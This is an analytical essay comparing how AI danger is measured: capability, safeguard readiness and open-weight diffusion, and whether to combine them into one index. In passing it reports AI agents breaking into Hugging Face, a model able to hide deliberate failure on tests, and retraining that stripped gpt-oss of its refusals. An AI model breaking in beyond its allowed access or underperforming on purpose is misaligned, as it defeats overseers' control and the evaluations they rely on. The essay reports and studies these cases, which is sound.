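In biology, the retrained model was one point ahead of o3 on one of OpenAI's tests and behind on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it was about level with o3 and three to five points ahead of the open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with browsing. In cybersecurity, specialised training in hacking hardly helped. The model stayed below o3, and neither completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. It mostly failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up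 on promising approaches too soon, and the training did little to fix these problems.

Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss but not the other open-weight models they compared it with. Retraining might have improved those models too, so the lead of gpt-oss in biology is probably overstated. However, the researchers used fairly simple tools and small sets of training data, so a determined group might get more out of gpt-oss than they did. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the release added little to what people could already download than evidence of the most gpt-oss can do.

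The study also shows that the model's built-in protections would do little to stop such an attacker. Retraining removed the refusals. OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of some biological data used to train gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model trained without that reduction. Governance was the stronger part of gpt-oss's safety readiness, because OpenAI assumed that the safeguards would fail and checked the consequences before releasing the model. The case for release depended on the model's limited capability.

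The gpt-oss weights have been public since August 2025. Wallace and colleagues give no lag in months, but o3 came out that April, so gpt-oss was at least three and a half months behind on tests where o3 did at least as well.

On this evidence, the decision to publish was reasonable, but the same evidence doesn't justify publishing the next model. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could push open-weight models to High or Critical levels without any one of them making a clear jump. If each of five releases scores four points more than the best open model before it, a reviewer who looks only at the increase may approve all five, and open models will have gained 20 points. A developer therefore has to compare a new model with a fixed danger level as well as with the models people can already download.

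### The profiles side by side

| Model | Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Capability | Similar to GPT-5.2 overall and Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber | CAISI, July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Readiness | Refused most openly malicious cyber questions but no exploit tasks | CAISI, July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | Diffusion | Weights public; about 6 months behind overall, 4 on cyber | Willison, June 2026, and CAISI, July 2026 |
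| GPT-6 Astra | Capability | 167 on the ECI; Critical level on cyber | Epoch AI and OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Readiness | Refused 91.5% of requests in jailbreak tests; reasoning harder to monitor than before | OpenAI and OpenAI, September 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Diffusion | Weights private; strongest cyber functions restricted; no lag yet | OpenAI, September 2026 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Capability | After harmful retraining, close to o3 in biology and below it on cyber | Wallace and colleagues, 2025 |
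| gpt-oss-120b | Readiness | Tested for the worst case before release; retraining removed nearly all refusals | Wallace and colleagues, 2025 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Diffusion | Weights public; small lead over other open models in biology | Wallace and colleagues, 2025 |

The capability results are enough to rank Astra first, although they don't share a scale. The readiness results can't be ranked because the tests were too different. CAISI asked 30 malicious questions, OpenAI used its own set of jailbreaks, and Wallace and colleagues retrained the model. The results don't show how often GLM-5.2 would refuse the requests that Astra faced.

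The sources also differ in independence. A government body tested both the capability and the safeguards of GLM-5.2. Astra's Critical designation and safeguard figures come from the company that sells the model. OpenAI also did the gpt-oss study itself, apart from the tests with SecureBio. None of the profiles includes society's defences, such as how fast hospitals install security updates, so the readiness entries cover only the model and its developer.

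### Where the measures ran into each other

A refusal can look like a lack of ability. The released gpt-oss scored zero on one set of written biology questions because it declined to answer, but after retraining it beat the human expert baseline. To address this problem, CAISI tested the American closed models twice. It turned off the outer layer of safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure capability, and turned it on to measure the safeguards. The refusal training inside the models stayed active in both tests, so some refusals could still have lowered the capability scores.

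Astra can hide deliberate failure, so weak monitoring also makes its capability score less trustworthy. OpenAI's evidence comes from cases in which researchers asked the model to fail, and Astra's scores on cyber tests were not low, so the concern is greater for later models and for tests with reassuring results.

An assessor has to know whether a model's weights are public before interpreting its refusal rate, because two models with the same rate could offer very different protection. Astra's users can't edit the model, but anyone with a copy of GLM-5.2 can remove its refusals, so its refusal rate describes only unmodified copies. CAISI therefore treats its results from prompting as a lower bound on how easily people can misuse an open-weight model.

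Some risk ratings combine capability and diffusion by design. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) rates cyber risk as "Limited" if the model doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open-weight models. A model with GLM-5.2's cyber skills would probably not have met that condition in August 2025, when open models were much weaker. By November 2026, people could download GLM-5.3, so the same model with the same safeguards could have met it.

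## How a combined index is built and what it hides

The profiles of GLM-5.2, GPT-6 Astra and gpt-oss-120b mix benchmark scores, refusal rates and months of lag. To combine such figures into one number, somebody has to choose which to include, decide whether a rise in each is good or bad, convert them to a common scale, weight them and calculate a total. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, divides this work into ten steps, including checks on the finished index. The handbook acknowledges that the result depends more on the builder's craft than on agreed scientific rules.

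### Choosing indicators and their direction

The OECD advises index builders to start by defining what they want to measure, not from whatever data they have. It also warns against mixing inputs with outputs. For example, an innovation index that adds research spending to the number of new products combines effort with results. A readiness index would have the same flaw if it added a company's published safety framework, which is an input, to the hours an expert needs to break the company's filter, which is an output.

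Some of the data will be missing. If a company doesn't disclose how it protects its model weights from theft, the builder can leave that indicator out, count non-disclosure as a failure, or estimate a value from similar companies. Most estimation methods assume that the gaps are unrelated to the missing values. That is doubtful here, because a company with poor security has more reason to withhold that information.

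The builder then has to decide whether each measure should raise or lower the total. This is easy for readiness, because better protection is always good, but harder for capability and diffusion, which bring both benefits and dangers. A model that can attack a browser can also find flaws for the browser's developers to fix, as OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber did with Firefox. Both criminals and hospitals can download open weights. If the index counts every gain in capability as added danger, a model that is better at cancer research will make the total look worse.

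Narrower indicators solve part of this problem. A builder who counts only skill at cyberattacks and weapons-related biology no longer has to treat progress in mathematics as a threat. But defenders also use the skill that a cyberattack score measures.

People will also disagree about direction because they want different things. A security ministry may count wide diffusion as a danger, while a development ministry in a country that can't afford the leading closed models may count it as progress. Fleurbaey (2026), in *On dashboards and indicators*, discusses a similar disagreement over how to measure social progress. He argues that no single index can serve a society with several reasonable ideas of what is good, and that each school of thought should have its own, which would mean a separate index for each ministry.

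### Putting the measures on one scale

Months of lag and points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) can't be added as they stand. The most common solution is min-max scaling, which runs from 0 at the lowest value to 1 at the highest:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The choice of endpoints for a measure's scale affects how much the measure counts in the index. Suppose a builder scores diffusion on a linear scale from 1 for no lag to 0 for a lag of 12 months or more. If the lag shrinks from eight months to four, the score rises by 0.33. If she sets the zero point at 24 months instead, the same change adds only 0.17, so she has halved its effect on the total before choosing any weights.

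Capability has no natural maximum, which makes its endpoints harder to choose. If she uses GPT-4's 126 points on the ECI as the minimum and GPT-6 Astra's 167 as the maximum, GPT-5, with 150, scores 0.59. Suppose the record rises to 181 a year later and she updates the maximum. GPT-5 falls to 0.44 although the model is unchanged, and the best model still scores 1, so the index would never show progress at the frontier. If she keeps the old maximum, the new model scores 1.34, and capability can keep rising until it outweighs the other two measures.

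Many builders instead standardise the values by their average and spread, as the *Safetywashing* study did. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) point out in *Ratings and rankings*, a study of six well-known indices, that this makes editions of an index hard to compare if the average and spread change between them. Both would change in a field that moves as fast as AI.

### What the weights mean

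Gross domestic product (GDP) can add up cars, haircuts and legal advice because prices provide the weights. If a car costs a thousand times as much as a haircut, it counts a thousand times as much. The components of an AI index, such as months of open-weight lag, have no market prices, so the builder has to set the weights another way. The OECD describes several options, including statistical methods, surveys, and exercises in which experts divide a budget of, say, 100 points among the indicators. It concludes that weights are value judgements whichever method the builder uses.

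Most index builders give everything equal weight. This is also a judgement, and the result depends on how they group the indicators. The Future of Life Institute averages six domain grades, so information sharing and existential safety each count for 17% of a company's score. If it averaged its 37 indicators directly, information sharing would count for 27% because it has ten indicators, and existential safety would count for 11% because it has four.

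In a weighted sum, the ratio of two weights is an exchange rate that determines how much of one measure makes up for a loss on another. The diffusion scale above covers 12 months, and a readiness scale might run from 0 for an F to 1 for an A, a range of 4 grade points. With equal weights, a change of 0.1 on one scale offsets a change of 0.1 on the other, so a lag that shrinks by 1.2 months is exactly offset by a rise of 0.4 grade points, the difference between a C+ and a B-. Anyone who publishes the index adopts that exchange rate, though few experts would defend it if asked directly.

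### Three invented worlds

The following example is invented. Capability (C), readiness (R) and diffusion (D) each run from 0 to 1. Readiness reduces danger, so the formula uses 1 − R, the lack of readiness:

danger index = (C + (1 − R) + D) / 3

| World | C | R | D | Danger index | Product C(1 − R)D | Benefit index (C + R + D) / 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.054 | 0.800 |
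| Y | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.533 | 0.150 | 0.533 |
| Z | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.533 | 0.054 | 0.267 |

All three worlds get the same danger index. World X has extremely capable AI and strong protections, and much of that capability is free to download. Its government should maintain the protections and help hospitals and network operators prepare for misuse of downloaded models. World Z has fairly capable AI with almost no protections, but hardly any of it is downloadable. Its government should press the few companies that control the models to add safeguards before they publish any weights. World Y is in the middle on all three measures and needs some of both policies.

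A builder might instead multiply the three scores, on the theory that AI is dangerous only if it is capable, poorly protected and widely available at once. The product separates world Y from the others, but X and Z still get the same result because X's danger scores (0.9, 0.1 and 0.6) are the same numbers as Z's (0.6, 0.9 and 0.1) in a different order. Any formula that treats the three measures alike gives X and Z the same result. Such formulas include the geometric and harmonic means, which *A new class of composite indicators* (Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni, 2022) places in one family with the ordinary average. They also include designs that use only the worst score or penalise uneven scores.

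Unequal weights separate X from Z, but they give other dissimilar worlds the same score. If capability counts for half and the other two components for a quarter each, X scores 0.625, Y 0.525 and Z 0.550. A fourth world with C at 0.5, R at 0.2 and D at 0.7 also scores 0.625, although it has much weaker AI and much weaker protections than X.

The product can also hide the risk from closed models. If nobody can download a capable model, D is 0 and so is the product, however capable and unprotected the closed models are. Yet OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anyone having to download a model.

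The last column counts capability and diffusion as benefits, so the three worlds no longer tie and X is far ahead. A minister who read only the danger index would think it didn't matter which world she lived in, while a colleague who read only the benefit index would try hard to get from Z to X. They would have the same data and differ only over whether capability and diffusion count as dangers or benefits.

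### Compensation

Worlds X and Z get the same danger index because X's readiness offsets its very high capability, and Z's low diffusion offsets its lack of protections. Changes over time can also offset each other. Suppose a world starts with C at 0.6, R at 0.5 and D at 0.4, for a danger index of 0.500. In the next quarter, companies strengthen their filters, raising R to 0.7, and one of them publishes a strong model's weights, raising D to 0.6. The index is still 0.500. A quarter later, the companies let their filters lapse, R returns to 0.5, and the index rises to 0.567.

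The release, which nobody can reverse, happened in the second quarter, but the index didn't change that quarter. A reader would conclude that nothing happened then and that something went wrong in the third. The better filters didn't make up for the release, because they protected closed models and had no effect on the copies people had downloaded. Multiplying makes this case worse, because the product falls from 0.120 to 0.108 in the quarter of the release, which shows up as an improvement.

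The usual way to limit compensation is to replace the average with a geometric mean, which for three scores is the cube root of their product. The United Nations did this in 2010 with its Human Development Index (HDI), which combines income, education and life expectancy. One very low score pulls a geometric mean down sharply, so a country can't easily make up for a very low education score with high income.

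This remedy has the opposite effect in a danger index. A low score means safety, so one reassuring score pulls the total down and makes the others matter less. The builder could reverse every score and multiply the resulting safety scores, (1 − C)R(1 − D), which gives 0.036 for X, 0.100 for Y and 0.036 for Z. This makes World Y the safest of the three, although multiplying the danger scores made it the most dangerous. Taking cube roots wouldn't change either order. The two formulas use the same data and method, and differ only in whether a high score means safety or danger.

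The OECD considers neither the average nor the geometric mean suitable if the builder believes that a gain on one goal can't make up for a loss on another. It suggests methods that compare countries or companies one indicator at a time and keep only the order of the scores. The result is a ranking, which is much less useful to a minister who wants to know whether her country is safer than last year.

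### Stated weights and actual influence

Even a builder with well-founded weights may not get the index she intended. Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a university dean who scores her staff on publications, teaching and administration. She standardises the three scores so that they vary equally, then gives them equal weights. Teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other and are uncorrelated with publications. The total then has a squared correlation of 0.66 with teaching and only 0.23 with publications. A researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as research, although they have equal weights.

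Differences in spread have a similar effect. If the three scores are uncorrelated but publications have seven times the variance of the others, publications account for 78% of the variation in the total. (Paruolo and colleagues give 1.6% for each of the other two, but their own formula gives 11%, which brings the sum to 100%.)

To measure influence in real indices, they ask how much less the total would vary, on average, if one indicator were fixed. This share is called the *main effect*:

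main effect of indicator i = variance of E(y | xᵢ) / variance of y

Here y is the total, and E(y | xᵢ) is its average among cases with the same score on indicator i. An indicator has a large influence if that average changes a lot with its score. If the relationship is a straight line, the main effect equals the squared correlation from the dean's example. The main effects can add up to more than 100% because correlated indicators share some of their influence.

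| Index | Stated weights | Main effects |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai university ranking, 2008 | 10% for two indicators, 20% for four | 65% and 76% for the two, 70% to 88% for the four |
| Times Higher Education university ranking, 2008 | 40% for academic reputation, 20% for teacher-student ratio | 81% and 21% |
| HDI, 2009 | 33% for GDP per person, 11% for school enrolment | 84% and 81% |
| HDI, 2010 | 33% for each of three parts | 84% to 90% |
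| Index of African Governance, 2008 | 20% for each of five parts | 76% for rule of law, 50% to 63% for the rest |
| Sustainable Society Index | 29% each for "sustainable use of resources" and "sustainable world" | About two-thirds and less than a tenth |

Only the 2010 HDI comes close to giving its components the influence its weights imply. In the 2009 version, GDP had three times the weight of school enrolment but about the same influence. The four indicators in that version were so closely correlated that they ranked countries in much the same way, which made the weights "little more than cosmetic".

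Adjusting the weights often can't fix this. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each part its stated importance in the five indices that use a weighted sum. Four of the five would have needed at least one negative weight, so that a better score on that indicator would lower the total. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a workable solution, which gave "sustainable world" a weight of 41% and "sustainable use of resources" 16%.

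Main effects also have limits. When indicators agree, each predicts the total well, and the choice of weights hardly matters. The mismatch does more harm when indicators are negatively correlated, as in the Sustainable Society Index, where some pairs had correlations as low as −0.62. Paruolo and colleagues suggest that builders could leave such parts unaggregated.

An AI index could easily have this problem. If safety frameworks work as intended, capability and lack of readiness will move in opposite directions. Suppose the three danger scores vary equally, capability and lack of readiness have a correlation of −0.6, and diffusion is unrelated to either. With equal weights, diffusion then has a main effect of 56%, while the other two have 9% each, so the index is a rough measure of diffusion. The better the frameworks work, the less the index reflects capability or readiness.

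Nobody could check this properly for a new AI index, because it would have too few values. Paruolo and colleagues had about 50 to 500 countries or universities to compare in each case, while a quarterly index of worldwide AI danger would have 12 values after three years.

### Whether the indicators share a cause

A doctor who takes a patient's temperature with five thermometers can average the readings because one temperature causes all of them. The average is more accurate than a single reading, and if one thermometer breaks, the other four give nearly the same answer. Statisticians call such readings *effect indicators* because they are effects of what is being measured. The items on a shopping bill are *cause indicators* because they make up the total. Bread and soap on the same bill have no common cause, and removing the soap makes it a different bill.

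To find out which kind she has, a builder can ask whether a change in the underlying quantity would move every indicator, and whether the index would still measure the same thing without one of them. She can also check how closely the indicators agree. The most common statistic for this is Cronbach's alpha. For k standardised indicators with an average correlation of r, it is

α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

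Researchers often look for a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.7. The 12 capability benchmarks in the *Safetywashing* study had an average correlation of 0.68, which gives an alpha of 0.96. This high consistency is part of the case for the ECI, which combines tests within one measure. Three measures with an average correlation of 0.1 would have an alpha of only 0.25.

Any quantities that rise over the same few years will correlate, so a high alpha wouldn't prove that capability, readiness and diffusion share a cause. If the builder measured diffusion by the score of the best open-weight model, it would follow frontier capability closely and alpha would go up, but she would have counted something close to capability twice. If she measured it by how many months open-weight models lag behind the frontier, the correlation might vanish. The OECD warns that correlations don't necessarily reflect an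 indicator's real influence on what the index is meant to describe, so she also has to consider what produces each indicator.

The three measures have largely separate causes. Capability depends mainly on training methods and computing power, resistance to attack on investment in safeguards, and diffusion on decisions to publish weights. Danger results from these three factors rather than causing them. A combined index therefore defines a quantity called AI danger rather than detecting one that already exists. Errors in the separate measures won't cancel out when averaged, as they would with thermometers measuring the same temperature.

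An index can define what it measures and still be useful, as many people find the HDI to be. But agreement among the indicators can't show that such an index works, so its builder has to compare the total with outcomes in the world.

The Global Health Security Index is one of the few that have been compared with outcomes. In October 2019 its developers scored 195 countries out of 100 on their readiness for epidemics, using 140 questions in six categories. The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. *Should policy makers trust composite indices?* (Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman, 2020) compared the ranking with Covid-19 deaths per million people up to June 2020. The two top-ranked countries were among the worst hit, while Jamaica and Fiji, ranked 147th and 168th, had almost eliminated the virus. Only 20 of 178 countries had a death ranking within 20 places of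 their readiness ranking, compared with about 39 expected if the two rankings were unrelated.

The data may explain part of this reversal. Rich countries probably counted their deaths more completely, and the pandemic reached some of them early because so many people travel through them. Six months of one pandemic is also a narrow test of readiness for biological threats in general. Even so, Kaiser and colleagues found no sign that using the index's six categories separately would have matched the outcome much better. They also report a criticism that some indicators could score only 0 or 100 while others used the whole range. The all-or-nothing indicators would tend to vary more and so influence the index more than their weights alone would allow.

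### The case for separate reporting

The objections to a combined index amount to an argument with three premises:

- Capability, readiness and diffusion can move in different directions.
- A change in each calls for a different response.
- Nobody can work out from the total which of them changed.

If all three are true, the total can't tell a government what to do, and it should have the separate measures.

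There is good evidence that the measures diverge. Anthropic's overall safety grade stayed the same while its models improved, and GPT-6 Astra raised the capability record without adding to what people can download. In mid-2026, however, all three measures got worse from a security point of view, so almost any danger index would have gone up. The argument still holds if the measures diverge only sometimes, because a government can't tell in advance when the total will be reliable.

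The premise about responses is mostly right, though some responses overlap. For example, fixing known software flaws faster helps against both more capable closed models and newly published open ones. Knowing which measure changed also matters less for decisions about the overall level of danger, such as how much to spend on AI security in total or whether to call an emergency meeting. But the people at that meeting need to know which measure changed to decide what to do, as worlds X and Z show.

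A reader can't recover C, R and D from the danger index alone, because one equation can't determine three unknowns. If each measure moves in steps of 0.1, 90 different combinations produce an index of 0.533, ranging from a world with no AI capability to one with the maximum. A more elaborate formula might leave fewer combinations for a given index value, but the reader would still have to guess among them.

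The best-known version of this argument comes from a 2009 report by a commission led by the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Amartya Sen and Jean-Paul Fitoussi, which looked for better measures of social progress than GDP. The commission compared a country's statistics to a car's dashboard. A meter that added the car's speed to the fuel left in its tank would not help the driver, who needs to see both. The commission argued that current well-being and sustainability, meaning whether that well-being can last, should likewise be measured separately. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Quality of life assessment is too important to be left to economists* quotes the comparison and calls the failure to link the two measures the report's weakest feature.

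The critic has a point, because drivers do combine figures from the dashboard. A car that uses 7 litres per 100 kilometres and has 21 litres left can go another 300 kilometres, and many cars display that range. The number is useful because its formula comes from physics and the result is in kilometres. But it gives only the range, so a driver still needs the speedometer to check whether she is speeding.

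Some combinations of AI measures could meet the same standard. If open-weight models match a new closed model's hacking skills after four months, and hospitals take six months to repair the flaws it can exploit, hospitals are exposed for two months. Both periods are measured in months, so one can be subtracted from the other without any weighting. A grade, a benchmark score and a lag have no common unit, so their sum depends on how each is weighted.

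### What publishing the components solves

Anyone who publishes a total can print the three measures beside it, so readers don't have to infer them from the total. This reply makes the third premise much less important, though it doesn't refute it. It shows that a total shouldn't appear alone, which is weaker than the conclusion that nobody should publish one.

Fleurbaey, who sat on the 2009 commission, thinks a total and its components belong together. If social welfare falls, everybody will want to know why, so statisticians should document the components as prominently as the total. A dashboard without a total has the drawback of leaving each user to construct one. He argues that if a government's decisions are consistent with one another, they already imply a ranking of possible outcomes, and a number can represent that ranking.

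His argument works best when the measures compete for the same money. A minister who moves £10 million from testing models to protecting hospitals has judged their relative value, whether or not she writes it down. The argument is weaker for decisions that depend on one measure at a time. A driver can decide to slow down when she is over the limit, or refuel when the tank is low, without combining speed and fuel into one number.

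Fleurbaey also objects that most index builders choose a list of domains and then look for a way to add them up, which leaves them with conventional weights. He wants them to start with a theory of what they value and derive the components from it. An AI index built this way would start with something like expected harm. The builder would estimate how much harm a given rise in capability causes at a given level of readiness and diffusion, and use those estimates to set the weights. Nobody has these estimates, but they would answer much of the complaint that the weights are arbitrary.

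People may ignore an index's components even when they are published. The Global Health Security Index included scores for its six categories, which might have helped a health ministry find its weak points. But Kaiser and colleagues recount that in late February 2020 President Trump said "we're rated No. 1", citing the overall ranking as evidence that the United States was well prepared for Covid-19.

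Publishing a total can also change what people do, because they may try to improve the number. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a policy maker who considers merging universities because larger ones score better in a popular ranking. A government with a target for the danger index would be similarly tempted. Persuading companies to publish better safety policies could be quicker and cheaper than preparing hospitals for attacks with downloaded models. If the readiness score also gave more credit for the policies, focusing on them would improve the index faster, even if hospitals were no safer.

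## The arguments for a single number

The case for a single number rests mostly on how people notice, compare and act on figures. A total can mislead people even when its publisher prints the components beside it, but separate figures are also of little use to a minister if nobody reads them or everybody quotes them selectively.

### Getting the public's attention

People who would never read a technical report can understand a single number. The best-known example is the Doomsday Clock, which expresses the danger of a man-made global catastrophe as the time left until midnight. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a Chicago-based advocacy group, has set it since 1947. According to UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026), the Bulletin moved it forward by four seconds on 27 January, the closest to midnight yet. Newspapers as far away as India covered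 the change.

Journalists use AI grades in the same way. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* criticised SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, for releasing Grok 4.5 without any safety information, and added that it "ranks a solid F" on the Future of Life Institute's index. The grade fit in one clause, while a summary of all 37 indicators would have taken much more space.

Attention is less useful if the public can't tell what the number is about. The Doomsday Clock originally concerned nuclear war, and Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock?* (2026) describes how the Bulletin later added climate change, biotechnology and AI. The Bulletin cited several of these threats for the 2026 move, so someone alarmed by it couldn't tell whether to campaign about nuclear weapons or climate change. Comparisons over time are also difficult, because the 1947 setting of seven minutes to midnight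 covered far fewer threats than today's 85 seconds.

A newsletter essay, *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine*, argues that the clock's settings have followed elite anxiety at least as closely as calculated danger. For example, the clock moved away from midnight in the 1960s despite nuclear near-misses. Repeated warnings may also lose their effect. The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* reports that some critics compare the clock to the boy who cried wolf.

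Mint calls the Doomsday Clock "not a prediction, but a call to action". By that standard it has done well, since people still argue about it after nearly 80 years. But a minister dividing a budget needs a measurement as well as a call to action.

### Making a decision

A company either releases a model or holds it back. However many tests it runs, its leaders must decide whether the results are acceptable taken together, and a single number would at least record that judgement. Outsiders could then check whether the company had applied the same standard to its previous model.

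But people can base a decision on several separate conditions without combining them into a total. For example, OpenAI places a model at its Critical level for cybersecurity if the model meets either of two conditions. How much each factor should count also depends on the decision. Refusal training should count for a lot when a company sells access to a model and for very little when it publishes the model's weights, so no single total suits both decisions.

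Separate conditions do require agreed tests, which the industry lacks. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) reports that nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when a model is powerful enough to need extra caution, but there is no common benchmark. A combined index wouldn't solve this problem, because calculating a total would also require comparable tests.

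### Preventing convenient choices

Anyone who publishes three figures can lead with the most flattering one. OpenAI could announce that GPT-6 Astra refuses far more jailbreak requests than its predecessor, a critic could reply that its reasoning is harder to monitor, and both could be telling the truth. If they had agreed before the tests on a formula for combining the results into a single number, neither could choose afterwards which result to emphasize.

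However, whoever writes the formula still has to choose how to combine the scores. In *A Comparative Review of Methods to Create a Composite Index* (2026), da Silva Vieira, Biggeri and colleagues invented data for ten countries and compared 13 ways of ranking them. One country had a high income and the worst possible environmental scores. It ranked first under principal component analysis, which the researchers included as a warning, and between sixth and last under most of the other methods. One method disqualified it. Countries with more even scores moved by at most two places.

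A builder who knew roughly how the measures would turn out could therefore choose a formula that gave the result she wanted, especially if the measures were far apart. She could do so again when the formula's benchmarks saturated and she had to revise it.

A publisher could instead commit to a fixed list of measures and print all of them in every edition. Readers could still quote selectively, but anyone could look up the measures they left out. And if experts set an index by judgement, as the Bulletin's do, the publisher has no formula to commit to.

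### Weighing the measures openly

Readers who see three figures will probably combine them in their heads, and two readers may weight them very differently. Suppose an official who cares most about protections gives lack of readiness half the weight, and capability and diffusion a quarter each. The invented World Z, with its weak protections, then scores 0.625 for danger, and World X, with its extremely capable AI and strong protections, scores 0.425. Her colleague gives lack of readiness a fifth of the weight and the other two measures two-fifths each. He gets 0.46 for Z and 0.62 for X, so the two officials disagree about which world is more dangerous.

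If neither official writes down their weightings, they could argue for an hour about which world is more dangerous without discovering why they disagree. With written weightings, they would see the reason immediately. This is a strong argument for making the weightings public, but a single total contains only one set, so publishing it would add a third opinion to the two officials' own.

Multi-criteria mapping, one of the methods in the review, deals with this by giving each weight a range. For instance, Da Silva Vieira and colleagues let the weight of carbon emissions vary between 20% and 40%, and tried two combinations of weights. The same country ranked first with one combination and third with the other. An AI index could also show how much its total depends on the weights, but it would then have a range instead of a single number.

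### Forecasting harm itself

Capability, readiness and diffusion matter largely because of the harm they might lead to, and people can measure harm in deaths, money or the probability of a stated event. Suppose a forecaster gives a 15% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cause at least $10 billion of damage before 2029. She has to consider how capable the models are, who can obtain them and how well companies and hospitals are protected, but she doesn't have to choose weights for combining these into a score. In 2029 anyone can check whether the attack happened.

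This is the best argument for a single number, because it replaces an arbitrary total with a claim about the world. But the figures that get the most attention are less useful than the invented example. The Korea Times cites computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that advanced AI will end humanity within thirty years. Nobody could score that forecast if humanity ended, and humanity's survival wouldn't prove it wrong.

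Such estimates are also hard to compare because they can cover different outcomes or make different assumptions about regulation. IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, the home page of a project at a Swiss business school, gives Elon Musk's estimate of an existential catastrophe as 20 to 30%. For a civilisational catastrophe, which humanity could survive, it gives estimates of 10 to 15% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 10% from Yoshua Bengio. It puts Hinton's figure at 10% if there is no strict regulation.

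Forecasts of smaller and more frequent harms avoid the scoring problem, but a single figure for all harm again requires weights, this time for deaths against money. If a probability rises from 15% to 20%, a minister still has to ask the forecaster which of the three measures caused the change.

### IMD's AI Safety Clock

IMD modelled its clock on the Doomsday Clock. When it launched the project in September 2024, IMD (2024) set the time at 29 minutes to midnight. The clock concerns "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", which IMD defines as autonomous AI systems that operate without human oversight and could cause significant harm. IMD assesses three dimensions:

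- *Sophistication* is how well AI reasons and solves problems.
- *Autonomy* is how far it can act without human input.
- *Execution* is how far it can affect the world through infrastructure, social networks, robots and weapons.

All three dimensions describe what AI can do or where people use it. Neither regulation nor open-weight models have a dimension of their own, although IMD calls regulation central to the assessment and believes that effective rules could slow the clock or turn it back. IMD considers laws, voluntary guidelines and companies' safety frameworks alongside the technology in each dimension.

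IMD combines desk research and the views of experts with a dashboard that follows more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds. It defends this mix by citing research in which combined judgements from independent assessors were more accurate than individual ones. That is a good reason to ask several experts about a quantity with a right answer, but it doesn't help them decide how many minutes a new European law should move the clock. Outsiders also can't repeat the assessment, because the dashboard is proprietary.

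| Date | Minutes to midnight | Main reasons IMD gave |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid progress in language models; early AI agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | Better agents; Chinese models; lack of unified regulation; ties with defence companies |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap, powerful open models; more agents; heavy investment; US deregulation; companies' shift from safety to sales |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5 and other new models; agents across whole companies; military AI |
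| March 2026 | 18 | Four leading models in 25 days; agents in everyday software; military AI; weaker US regulation |

IMD (2025) describes each dimension in a few words for the first four settings but gives no scores. It puts the open-model surge of February 2025 under sophistication, and deregulation under execution. A reader who wanted to follow diffusion or readiness would have to look for them under dimensions with other names.

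The move to 18 minutes shows how little a reader can infer from one change. IMD (2026) describes developments that should have pushed the clock in opposite directions. The European Union began enforcing its AI Act, with fines of up to 7% of global revenue. In the United States, President Trump issued an executive order against state AI laws, and the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to remove its safeguards for military use. The net change of two minutes could mean two forward and none back, or five forward and three back. IMD also mentions 4,000 job cuts at the payments company Block without explaining whether they affected the setting.

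Readers can fairly conclude that IMD's experts thought the risk had grown since September 2025, but not by how much, because a minute has no fixed value. Extending the trend of 11 minutes in 18 months would put midnight in about September 2028, but IMD doesn't claim to predict when uncontrolled AI will arrive. The meaning of midnight has also changed. At the launch, it was the point at which uncontrolled AI could inflict significant harm, but a year later it was the moment when the AI could become uncontrollable or dangerously misaligned, which might come well before any harm.

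A clock that hasn't moved is just as hard to interpret. In early September 2026 it still stood at 18 minutes, although OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July and OpenAI had just placed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level. In March, IMD had named the signals that might cause the next move, including models that coordinate with other AI systems and agents that work across organisations with little human oversight. The break-in looks at least close to both. IMD may have decided that the break-in wasn't serious enough, or it may not have made its next assessment yet, since its last two updates came after gaps of about six and seven months.

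IMD's written explanations are more informative than its clock. The March article notes that "sophistication and security do not advance in lockstep", which is a reason to measure them separately.

### Q16's quarterly panel

Q16, a public benefit corporation, plans to produce a number that is easier to interpret. Its *volunteer for an independent quarterly assessment* argues that the public shouldn't rely on the heads of AI companies, who have a conflict of interest, to judge how close superintelligence is. The company wants volunteer experts to make the assessment every quarter instead, and to publish the result free of charge.

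The headline figure will run from 0 to 1 and show how close the panel judges AI to be to a defined threshold. The experts will answer specific questions about what changed during the quarter rather than give AI a general rating, and Q16 will derive the headline figure from their answers. It will publish the median and the spread, but not individual scores.

The spread is an advantage over IMD's clock. If five experts answer 0.45, 0.48, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, the median is 0.50 and they broadly agree. If they answer 0.10, 0.20, 0.50, 0.80 and 0.90, the median is the same but they hardly agree. A minister should treat those two results very differently.

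If the headline figure of 0.6 is the probability that AI has already crossed the threshold, it is an ordinary probability and should approach 0 or 1 as the evidence becomes clear. If it means that AI has covered 60% of the distance to the threshold, the panel needs a unit of capability, which nobody has. Changes in the panel's membership can also move the figure. If the median rises from 0.40 to 0.46 after several volunteers have left and others have joined, the new members may just be more easily impressed, and outsiders couldn't check this without individual scores.

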